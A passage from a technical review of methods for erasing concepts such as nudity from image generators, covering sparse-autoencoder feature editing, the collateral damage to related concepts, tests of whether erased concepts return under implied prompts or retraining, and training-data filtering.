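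*HOSE* applies this approach to harmful content. It changes the weights only in directions that a set of benign concepts hardly uses, and adjusts how strict this rule is for each layer. The edited model produced 80% fewer harmful images than the unedited one, and lost some image quality, though less than with other editing methods. The remaining harmful images and the loss of quality are both consistent with overlap, but an imperfect method could also produce them. Separating these explanations would require measuring κ for nudity and violence, with anatomy, art and medicine as the neighbours.

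## Whether sparse features isolate the concept

Nudity and anatomy might overlap in a generator's raw activations but be separable in a better description of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides one such description. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, called the dictionary. If one feature represented only nudity, an engineer could switch it off without affecting anatomy, skin or people.

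### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design, which they applied to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder multiplies the activation *x* by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU. This gives a strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) for every feature, and there are far more features than numbers in the activation. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions *d*ᵢ and a constant *b*:

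$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, so training leaves most features at zero. The largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which, on average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or part of one). The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

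This loss does not refer to human concepts. Researchers hope that the directions that allow short descriptions will also be ones people recognise, and many are. But Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the network's own features.

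### SAeUron

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) adapted the technique to erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used a version of the model fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles, and collected activations from 81,600 prompts at 50 denoising steps. Each activation uses 1,280 numbers to describe one patch of a 16 × 16 grid, and the dictionary has 20,480 features. The encoder keeps only the strongest features, 32 per patch on average, and sets the rest to zero, rather than penalising strength. Objects and styles have separate SAEs because different cross-attention blocks of the U-Net most influence each.

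To erase a concept *c*, the method works as follows:

1. It collects activations from prompts that contain the target (𝒟_c) and from prompts that don't (𝒟_¬c).
2. It scores every feature *i* at each denoising step *t*:

$$\text{score}(i,t,c)=s_i(\mathcal{D}_c)-s_i(\mathcal{D}_{\neg c}),\qquad s_i(\mathcal{D})=\frac{\mu_i(\mathcal{D})}{\delta+\sum_k \mu_k(\mathcal{D})}$$

3. It selects the features whose scores exceed a very high percentile.
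4. During generation, wherever a selected feature is stronger than its average, it multiplies the feature's strength by γμᵢ(𝒟_c), where γ is negative. The decoder turns the result back into an activation for the next block.

Here μᵢ(𝒟) is the average strength of feature *i* at step *t* on a set of activations 𝒟, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The fraction *s*ᵢ(𝒟) is the feature's share of all feature activity, so the score is high for a feature whose share is much larger when the target is present. The method selected only one feature per style and an average of 1.9 per object.

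Because γ is negative, the edit pushes the activation in the opposite direction rather than just removing the feature. The strength needed varies a lot between objects. Cywiński and Deja tuned γ separately for each one, from −1 for jellyfish to −30 for cats.

The SAEs left 18–20% of the variance unexplained, and the software adds this remainder back unchanged. This protects image quality, but any trace of the target concept in the remainder survives the edit. Baker (2026) writes in *ESSI* that later blocks and the text prompt can restore a concept after an edit removes it at one block.

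The score also depends heavily on the images chosen for comparison. Suppose an engineer wants to erase nudity, and two features have these shares of the activity (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Nudes | Office workers | Swimmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare skin | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Exposed genitals | 2% | 0% | 0% |

When the comparison images show office workers, the feature for bare skin scores 5 points and the feature for exposed genitals scores 2. A method that selects only the highest-scoring feature will therefore suppress skin and damage pictures of swimmers. When the comparison images show swimmers, bare skin scores only 1 point and the method selects the feature for exposed genitals instead. Baker's variant computes the score only inside the part of the image that shows the concept, which excludes a bedroom in the background but not skin.

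UnlearnCanvas measures how often a classifier no longer finds the target, how often it still recognises other concepts of the same kind, and how often it recognises the other kind (the style after an object's erasure, or the object after a style's):

| Target and method | Target removed | Same kind recognised | Other kind recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Style, SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
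| Object, SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Object, SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron was the best of the ten methods at removing styles. It was worse at removing objects than SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights, and removing an object often spoiled the style as well. In Wang and colleagues' independent comparison, SAeUron preserved only 59% of neighbouring concepts.

An SAE may also lack features for material missing from its training prompts. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on half of the styles, their method removed those styles in 99.8% of images but removed styles the SAE hadn't seen in only 51.0%. Erasing an unseen style also reduced recognition of other styles to 67.4%. An SAE trained without anatomy plates may have no feature that distinguishes them from other nudes.

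### One feature that detects nudity

*D-SCOPE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test for a nudity feature. They used SANA-Sprint, a transformer-based generator that can make an image in a single step, and an SAE with 18,432 features. They wrote prompts for nude and non-nude versions of 40 scenes and generated two images from each prompt. They used half of the scenes to find the feature and half to test it. The test also included 40 images chosen as likely false alarms, such as swimwear, sports clothing, close-ups of faces and bare limbs. People labelled the images by what they showed, because the generator didn't always follow the prompt.

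The researchers scored each image by averaging a feature's 16 strongest patches, then chose the feature that best separated 77 labelled images. On 118 new images, 35 of them nude, the chosen feature, 4867, reached an AUROC of 0.980. Averaging over anywhere from 4 patches to all 1,024 selected the same feature and gave almost the same result.

Xu and colleagues give no separate score for the 40 non-nude images likely to cause false alarms, but the overall AUROC of 0.980 limits how low that score could be. Pairing each of the 35 nude images with each of the 83 non-nude ones gives 2,905 pairs, and this AUROC means that about 58 of them are ranked in the wrong order. The 40 difficult images account for 1,400 of the pairs. Even if all 58 errors were among those, the AUROC on the difficult images would still be about 0.96.

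This model has something close to a feature for visible nudity. A marble Venus or a photograph of a breast examination should also activate it, so the test doesn't show whether any feature separates harmful nudes from harmless ones. Xu and colleagues say that nudity alone does not make an image harmful in every context.

Detecting a concept is also easier than removing it. Xu and colleagues didn't suppress feature 4867, but they did suppress single features for ten artistic styles, using a version of SAeUron's rule. For each of two generators, they picked the dictionary that removed the target style most often while a classifier still recognised at least 90% of other styles and 90% of objects. The best dictionaries removed the style in 53.8% of images on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on the other generator, Nitro-1-PixArt. These averages hide large differences:

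| Style | Removed on SANA-Sprint | Removed on Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |

Some dictionaries removed more, but mostly by damaging styles indiscriminately. One for SANA-Sprint removed 89.0% of target styles, but recognition of other styles fell to 52.6%. Suppressing the feature for a different style also removed the target in 49.5% of images, so over half of the apparent success did not depend on choosing the right feature. Reconstruction error does little to identify bad dictionaries. One of the 150 SAEs in the study explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features.

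### What disappears along with nudity

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suppresses nudity features in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It selects them using matched pairs of prompts, one describing a scene with nudity and the other describing the same scene without it. A feature's importance is its average strength multiplied by the share of denoising steps at which it ranks among the strongest. PEAK selects features that are important for the nude prompts but not for their counterparts.

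It then fine-tunes the generator so that the selected features fall towards zero while the others stay unchanged. After training, the generator can produce images without the SAE. On I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 582 to 6. Image quality collapsed without the requirement to preserve the other features, so suppressing a few features through the weights evidently changes many others.

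Matched prompts hold the room and the pose constant, but taking off clothes exposes armpits and bellies as well as breasts, so features for all of them look specific to nudity. Under Chen and colleagues' grouping, PEAK reduced detections of breasts, buttocks and genitalia from 318 to 4, and of armpits, bellies and feet from 264 to 2. The resulting Genital Ratio Difference of −0.5% means that PEAK spares ordinary body parts no more than sensitive ones. Jiang and colleagues count both groups as nudity, so by their definition both reductions are a success.

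They also set smaller groups of features to zero and counted what NudeNet still found:

| Features set to zero | Armpits | Bellies | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that each group controls its own body part. That is fair for the belly feature, which removed 72% of bellies and only about a tenth of the other body parts. It is less convincing for the breast features, which also removed 67% of armpits and 61% of bellies. These features may represent bare torsos in general, or suppressing them may have put a shirt on the person, which would cover all three areas. The counts fit both explanations, and the difference matters to someone who wants to draw a swimmer with the model.

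For violence, Jiang and colleagues analyze the features qualitatively instead of running a similar experiment. Even a feature that detected blood perfectly would be active in pictures of surgery and blood donation.

Nude images also share the human figure with harmless ones. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) looked at the six most active features in each of four blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, while it generated a naked figure. Features related to nudity were strongly active in one block of the U-Net's downsampling half. According to earlier research they cite, this block controls an image's overall composition. Suppressing features there could therefore affect whether a person appears at all, which may help explain why suppressing nudity features sometimes removes people from images.

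Concept Acupuncturist uses the SAE only to prepare training examples. It records the block's inputs, computes the outputs the block would produce with the target's features suppressed, and trains the block to produce those outputs. This avoids the delay SAeUron adds to generation, which Xiahou and colleagues measured at 73.3% extra time on SDXL-Turbo. Concept Acupuncturist raised the rate of successful forgetting by 36.34 percentage points over the best earlier method, averaged over four concepts. But if the selected features also partly represent "person", the training builds that mistake into the weights.

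Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, address the shared features directly. They point out that "nudity" and "person" both involve features for the human body. Their method, ItD, applies an SAE to the text encoder and takes the features *F* of the target, minus those of every concept *r* in a retain set *R*:

$$\hat{F}_{\text{target}} = F_{\text{target}} \setminus \bigcup_{r\in R} F_r$$

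With "person" in the retain set, the method keeps the body features. But each addition to the retain set can only shrink the set of features to erase. If an engineer also adds "life drawing", "Venus de Milo" and "skin examination", the features for nudity may leave that set too, and the method would have little left to suppress. ItD usefully exposes this conflict, but it can't create a feature that separates the harmful nudes from the others.

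### Why features and concepts don't match

Some of the overlap may come from the SAE rather than the generator. The SAE can merge two features that the generator stores separately, because sparse training favours short descriptions over the ones people would choose.

Feature splitting happens when several dictionary features divide up one concept. SANA-Sprint's dictionary had one feature that detected nudity well, while PEAK's had separate features for armpits, bellies and breasts. The two generators also differ, so the dictionary may not be the only cause. An engineer who misses one of these features leaves part of the concept in place. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need a larger dictionary to get their own feature. "Nude" could therefore have a feature in a small dictionary, while "nude in a medical illustration" might have one only in a much larger dictionary.

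Feature absorption leaves holes in a general feature. Suppose nudity adds a direction *n* to the activation and the Venus de Milo adds a perpendicular direction *s*, both of length 1. A dictionary with separate features for the two needs both of them to describe the statue, and the sparsity penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along *n* + *s* reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of

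$$\lVert n+s\rVert=\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$$

Training therefore favours a separate feature for the whole Venus de Milo, and the nudity feature stays inactive when the statue appears. Switching off "nudity" would then spare the statue. But any common type of pornography could also acquire its own feature and remain after the erasure. The exceptions depend on which combinations are frequent in the SAE's training data, not on which images people want to keep.

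Correlated attributes can share a feature for the same reason. If nudity and a hospital bed usually occur together, one feature for both incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. But it poorly reconstructs the less common images that contain only one of them, so SAE training has to balance sparsity against accuracy. Suppressing the merged feature removes hospital beds along with nudity, even if the generator represents the two completely separately.

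Some concepts also don't lie along a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose activations form curved sets, which they call manifolds. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week form smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday" changed the model's predictions just as gradually, so the model uses this geometry.

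If a concept's values lie on a circle, four features that point right, up, left and down can describe any of them. The point at 45° is (0.71, 0.71), which needs "right" and "up" in equal amounts. If an engineer sets "right" to zero, the point moves to (0, 0.71), which is inside the circle and matches none of the concept's values. Bhalla and colleagues give this as one reason steering with single features is often unreliable. It also means a feature can have a clear effect on one part of a concept and a confusing effect on the next.

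They describe three ways in which an SAE can handle such a set:

- In capture, a small fixed group of features covers the whole set, and the same group is active at every point.
- In shattering, each feature responds only to its own small region.
- In dilution, many redundant features are active at every point, some specialised and some not.

Sparse features can in principle capture a set that lies in a *k*-dimensional space spanned by *k* of them. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder does this if the reconstruction error is low and every pair of features in the dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2*k* − 1). The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/9 for a set that needs five dimensions, so concepts that need more dimensions require features that overlap less. In tests on synthetic data with 512 features, capture worked best when about four were active at a time and worsened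 with more or fewer. Real SAEs mostly produced a mixture that the team classes as dilution.

That study did not test nudity, which might form a curved set because people can be more or less undressed, from a winter coat to swimwear to nothing. If so, an engineer would do better to look for a group of features that work together than for one nudity feature. Bhalla and colleagues propose finding such groups by checking which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other.

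### Separating concepts with labels

If ordinary training mixes concepts, researchers can add a training term that separates them. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) do this with SAEParate, described in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. They developed it because erasing "dogs in cartoon style" with SAeUron also damages flowers in cartoon style, since the two share features.

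SAEParate averages the encoder's output over the patches of an image, with more weight on patches that attend to the concept's words, and scales the result to a vector *u* of length 1. It then adds a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

*N* is the number of samples in the batch, *P*(*i*) contains the other samples with the same label as sample *i*, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is low when samples with the same label have similar features and samples with different labels don't. For example, suppose τ = 0.1 and sample *i* has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one sample that shares its label and 0.8 with one that doesn't. The loss is ln(1 + *e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.2, the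 loss drops to about 0.001.

Kim and colleagues also gave the encoder an extra nonlinear layer, since a single layer may not be flexible enough to rearrange the concepts. On UnlearnCanvas, SAEParate erased styles and objects better than the earlier methods, with the largest gains on combinations of the two. In their examples, it removes cartoon dogs but preserves cartoon flowers and ink-style dogs. This supports their claim that shared SAE features caused part of SAeUron's damage, and that this part was avoidable.

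But the labels now determine where the boundary lies. If an engineer labels images only as "nude" or "not nude", a pornographic photograph and an anatomy plate get the same label, and the contrastive loss makes their features more alike. An SAE trained this way could be worse for a medical illustrator than one trained without labels. Separate labels for "medical nude" and "pornographic nude" would make their features less alike, but the people who write the labels would have to settle the disputes about art, news and consent.

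Methods that train without labels also depend on human choices. SAeUron needs prompts with and without the target, PEAK needs matched prompts, and Xu and colleagues used 77 labelled images to find their feature. These methods use labels to select from existing features, whereas SAEParate uses them to shape the features themselves. *SAEmnesia* (2025) goes further by training each labelled concept to use its own designated feature. Kim and colleagues object that one feature per concept may be too restrictive for fine-grained combinations, and "nude in a medical setting" is one such combination.

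### Sparse features in language models

Before researchers tried erasure with SAEs on image models, Farrell, Lau and Conmy used SAE features in 2024 to remove some hazardous biology knowledge from a language model. They identified the relevant features from their activity and changed them while the model ran, as the later image methods did. The attempt is now mainly of historical interest.

A broad topic such as biology is a fairly easy target for this approach. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) tested a much narrower target, the facts about individual authors in TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs. The same process produced the authors to forget and those to keep, so their texts share a style, vocabulary and format. Using ordinary SAE features damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it should keep almost as much as its knowledge of those it should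 forget.

Zehavi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction loss. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, each with mean squared length *E*ⱼ (its energy), and the SAE captures a fraction *C*ⱼ of each, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j)$$

An SAE therefore lowers its loss most by describing large components well. In activations from the language model Qwen, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions that remained in the target texts after the team removed the background. At that ratio, capturing all of the target lowers the loss no more than capturing another 0.3% of the background. The team presents this as an incentive to favor the background, not as proof that SAEs must fail.

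Their method, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive loss much like SAEParate's. SCALPEL rewrites the texts about each author in several ways, keeping names and dates fixed, and trains the SAE to give these versions similar features. The contrasting examples come from material the model should keep, so training never pushes two authors apart just because the model should forget both. A separate block of features describes what the texts have in common, and SCALPEL can remove only features outside that block. It picks those that are much more active on the target than on the background and subtracts their contribution from the original activation. It does not replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, because doing so made the models worse at material they were supposed to keep, even with no features removed.

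Across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, SCALPEL was much more selective than standard SAEs. It was also competitive with Gradient Difference and RMU, two established methods that retrain the weights. However, Zehavi and colleagues do not claim that SCALPEL deletes the knowledge from the model.

The energy argument probably applies differently to pictures. A naked body often fills much of the image, so an SAE is likely to learn a feature for nudity, and SANA-Sprint's dictionary did contain one. The cues that make a nude medical, such as a caption or a gloved hand, may be smaller. If so, training only for reconstruction would tend to produce a good feature for nudity and a poor one for the distinction between medical and other nudity, which a medical illustrator needs. A contrastive loss could correct this, but only if the training data includes enough medical nudes as examples to keep.

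## Erased, or only harder to reach

When an edited model stops drawing nudes on request, it may have lost the concept altogether. It may also still hold the concept and steer away from it, or it may only have lost the link between the word "nude" and the pictures. A researcher who types "nude" and counts the results can't tell these outcomes apart. Other tests should separate them, at least in pure cases:

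| What happened | Prompt names the target | Prompt implies the target | Model finishes a picture that already contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept lost | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Concept held but avoided | Absent | Mostly absent | Often returns |
| Word no longer linked to it | Absent | Returns | Returns |

The difference matters for entanglement because an edit that removes little also tends to damage little. Cutting the link between a word and its pictures can leave the model's ability to depict skin, poses and bodies intact, so it can still produce anatomy and sculpture, but also nudity. A good score on neighbouring concepts can therefore mean either that an erasure was precise or that it was shallow. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, for example, SEOT preserved most neighbouring concepts but often still produced the erased concept under indirect prompts.

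### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two models of what erasure does. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. The probability that a model produces image *x* for prompt *c* is

$$P(x\mid c)\;\propto\;P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

How likely a model is to produce an image from a prompt depends on how likely it is to produce that image without any prompt and how strongly it associates the image with the prompt. Guidance-based avoidance changes the association, so that the prompt produces other images. Destruction-based removal leaves the association intact and makes the model less likely to produce images of the target without a prompt. By this definition, cutting the link between a word and its images is a kind of avoidance, because the model remains as likely as before to produce those images unprompted.

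The team used seven methods to erase ten objects (including a church, a garbage truck and a golf ball) and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and generated more than 100,000 images. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on pictures of the target, so that the model gets worse at generating them. Another, the task vector method, trains a copy of the model to be better at generating the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

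The probes fall into four kinds. The first gives the model visual context, such as a picture with a part missing or one that the original model has begun. The second adds randomness during generation, and the third uses a classifier to steer generation towards the target. The fourth tracks what each model draws in place of the target as the erasure progresses.

The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the object. In the two middle columns, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest:

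| Method | Target, named in the prompt | Target, begun for 5 steps | Target, begun for 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

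All seven methods would pass an ordinary test, but after five steps from the original model they split into two groups. The target came back most often with the methods that best preserved other concepts (the rank correlation between the five-step column and the last column is 0.93). UCE, which preserved the most neighbours in the 13-method comparison, is at the top of both columns here, so it probably seems more precise than it is partly because its erasure is shallow.

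A partly drawn picture gives the edited model information about the target, so a model might still finish a half-drawn church even if churches had been erased from it. But the gradient ascent models were given the same kind of help and almost never finished the object. General damage can't fully explain their failure, because they still drew about half of the other concepts recognisably.

The remaining probes gave less consistent results. When the models filled a hole in an image, the task vector models matched the target better than ESD-u (a CLIP score of 25.9 against 23.9, with 29.5 for the original model), although the table suggests that they had lost more. Extra randomness raised recognition of the target from 13–20% to 22–31% for UCE and the two versions of ESD, but that probe kept the best of 24 images per prompt, so part of the gain may come from more attempts. Lu and colleagues conclude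 that most existing methods rely on avoidance, but accept that some, such as STEREO, don't fit neatly into either class.

They also report that destruction harms related concepts more than avoidance does. The evidence for this is weaker than for damage in general, because the "other concepts" in the table are the study's other targets, which can be as unrelated as a French horn and a golf ball. Their example images support the claim more directly. As gradient ascent or a task vector takes effect, pictures of the target gradually degrade into a nearby concept, while ESD switches abruptly to varied pictures like those the model makes without a prompt. One would also expect more harm to related concepts if lowering the probability of the target's images lowers that of similar images.

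Hostile prompts and further training can also bring erased concepts back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tests UCE and ESD and concludes that such edits often change only surface behaviour.

### A starry night without Van Gogh's name

An ordinary prompt can bring back an erased concept. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) used the erasure method SPM to remove "Van Gogh style" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked for a painting of a starry night. The model painted it in Van Gogh's style. The prompt didn't name him, but *The Starry Night* is one of his best-known works, so the words "starry night" also lead to his style.

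Their benchmark, EraseEval, measures this for 11 methods and 18 concepts. For most concepts, GPT-4o wrote prompts that made the original model draw the target without naming it; for the other seven, the team wrote prompts by hand or took them from an existing collection. Each edited model then received the same prompts. The score is

$$M_2=\lambda\,\cos\big(E(x_{\text{original}}),\,E(x_{\text{edited}})\big)$$

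*E* turns an image into a vector, and λ is 0 if two separate checks both find the target in the edited model's image, and 1 otherwise. A score of 0 means the target reappeared. A high score means it did not reappear and the rest of the picture changed little. Even a perfect erasure would score below 1, because the original image contains the target.

Artistic styles show the effect best, because every method had removed them successfully when the prompt named them. The first column of this table uses a similar score that compares captions instead of images. The last column is the match between images and everyday captions, relative to the original model:

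| Method | Style named | Style implied | Van Gogh implied | Everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| SPM | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.98 |
| MACE | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Receler | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| SDD | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

For Van Gogh, seven of the 11 methods scored 0, meaning his style returned in every test image. SDD, a fine-tuning method, was best at preventing this, but it also ruined everything else the model drew. Receler came second and lost little on everyday captions, though in *EraseBench*, using it to erase cats also removed most tigers.

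Copyrighted characters and celebrities returned less often, with average scores of 0.43–0.69 and 0.48–0.75. Results for some objects are hard to interpret, because several methods had failed to remove cats, dogs and frogs even when the prompt named them. The results for the painter Greg Rutkowski look much better than those for Van Gogh (0.55–0.92), but the team wrote his prompts by hand, and the checking models may not recognise his style as easily.

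A prompt can also produce nudity without naming it. Fuchi and Takagi cite an earlier benchmark, Six-CD, in which a prompt for a model and an oil painting produced a nude about 13% of the time. An edit that affected only the word "nude" would not prevent those images. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark, tested five methods and found that none fully eliminated a concept under implicit descriptions, yet they often made visually related concepts worse.

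### What a recovery test can prove

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Fuchi and Takagi tested nudity, but Shi, Wei and colleagues did in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026). They computed a fixed direction from the original model's response to a concept, added it to the edited model's activations during generation, and checked whether the concept returned. For five methods of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found nudity in 48–77% of test images after the direction was added, compared with at most 6% with a random direction. Recovery met the team's criterion in 26 of 28 cases for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted material.

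These counts are somewhat generous because the team ran two versions of each test and reported the better one. When they fixed the settings in advance and retested cats after UCE, the cat returned in only 7 of 48 images. More seriously, the added direction itself contains information about the target, so a model might respond to it even after losing much of its own. Shi, Wei and colleagues leave open how much their models retained. Failure to recover a style is also weak evidence that it was erased, since a different kind of direction restored the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet where theirs mostly failed.

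An experiment on image classifiers shows how misleading this type of test can be. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods by restoring the original model's features for the forgotten class. One method retrained a general-purpose model on data without any pictures of birds. The retrained model recognised no birds, but after the restoration it recognised up to 99.6% of them. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from the model's earlier general training. The restored features may also have caused much of the recovery themselves, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

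A stricter test compares the edited model with models that never saw the target. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten such classifiers from scratch and measured how similarly other models represented the forgotten images. On a scale where 1 means the same geometry, another model trained without those images averaged 0.80 against the ten, while the original model scored 0.58. SCRUB, an unlearning method that had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, scored 0.52, so by this measure it had not brought the model any closer to one that never saw the images. A low score doesn't prove that knowledge remains, though, because a badly damaged model also differs from a retrained one.

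Researchers on language models disagree about what should count as erasure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt or trigger recovers it, even if light retraining can bring some of it back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also requires that nobody can recover it from the hidden states. The weaker standard may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it offers much less assurance once anyone can download the weights.

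### What stays in the weights

In a large generator, nobody can read a concept directly from the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore used two-layer networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, training them to recognise whether an input satisfies any clause of a logical formula. A clause might require four particular variables to be true at once. Each clause stands for a concept and appears in the first layer as a neuron with clearly positive weights on the clause's variables.

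The team erased one or two clauses with each of three methods, adjusted so that the network stopped recognising the target but still recognised the others. Besides gradient ascent and task vectors, they used distillation, in which a new network learns from the old one's answers on everything except the target. They then trained the edited networks further on the other clauses only and counted how often the target returned, meaning that the network again recognised at least 80% of its examples:

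| Method | Change in weights | Target returned, separate clauses | Target returned, clauses that share inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.99–1.01 | 0% | 6% |

The change is the cosine distance between the weights before and after, measured on the separate clauses. A distance of 0 means the weights point the same way as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular. The first two methods left the structure that encoded the target almost entirely intact, and a small change was enough to suppress it. Similarly, in *Hidden not Deleted*, restoring one bias partly exposed a feature that suppression had hidden.

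The last column is the most relevant to entanglement, because clauses that share inputs resemble concepts that share parts, as nudity shares skin and pose with swimming. When clauses shared inputs, the target returned more often, and usually sooner. Kodama and colleagues suggest that training on the other clauses restores the shared parts, and the target comes back with them. The we ​ights are consistent with this. After task-vector erasure, further training moved the target's weights almost entirely along the line of the original edit, whereas random drift would have moved them in many directions. If generators behave similarly, harmless training on swimmers and statues could unintentionally undo part of a nudity erasure. Nobody has shown that they do, and these networks are very different from Stable Diffusion.

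Whether a method destroys a concept or only suppresses it may depend on how strongly an engineer applies it. Gradient ascent and task vectors were the clearest examples of destruction in Stable Diffusion, but here they barely changed the weights. The settings may explain the difference, because Kodama and colleagues chose ones that spared the other clauses, while the same methods did considerable damage in the image study.

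### Munch and the marble statue

Better tests would not settle what an erasure should remove. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also weaken Edvard Munch's, and whether the reverse should also hold. When Amara and colleagues erased Hieronymus Bosch, the model also got worse at Albrecht Altdorfer's style, which they counted as damage. The same problem arises with categories. Saha and colleagues erased "sports" and counted it as an evasion when the model still drew a blue kite, though few people would have expected the kite to disappear.

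*Position* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that unlearning should aim for the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data. A model that had never seen a Van Gogh would still learn Munch's style from Munch's own paintings, even if Van Gogh influenced Munch, and it would paint a starry night in some other style. By that standard, removing Van Gogh should have very little effect on the model's ability to imitate Munch, and a prompt for "starry night" should not bring back Van Gogh's style.

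For nudity, the result of applying this standard depends on which images someone decides to leave out. A model trained without any nudes would have no examples of bare marble torsos, so it would probably be worse at depicting classical sculpture. If only pornography were left out, the model could probably still combine what it learned from statues and anatomy plates with photographs of swimmers to make the kind of realistic nude the engineer wanted to prevent.

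A model that can draw the Venus de Milo has to know the shape of a naked body. If it must still depict sculpture, it should keep that knowledge and avoid using it for pornography, rather than lose nudity completely. Such avoidance is the outcome that Lu and colleagues found easiest to reverse with their probes.

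## Separating the concept before or during training

Nearly all the methods described so far start from a finished model, which has already learned nudity together with skin, statues and swimmers. A developer who trains a new model can instead leave images of the target out of the training data, or keep them but confine what the model learns about the target to a removable part of the network.

### The two errors of a filter

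Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, define filtering exactly. A concept *c* is a yes-or-no property, such as "is a person less than 18 years old", together with a function *L*꜀ that returns "true" for every image of something with that property. The developer removes those images from the dataset *D* and trains on the rest:

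$$D_{\text{filtered}} = D\setminus\{x\in D : L_c(x)=\text{true}\}$$

People can't label billions of images, so in practice an automatic detector replaces *L*꜀. The detector sometimes removes harmless images, so the model learns less about benign subjects. It also misses some images of the target, and the model learns from those. Making a detector stricter usually means it misses fewer target images but removes more harmless ones.

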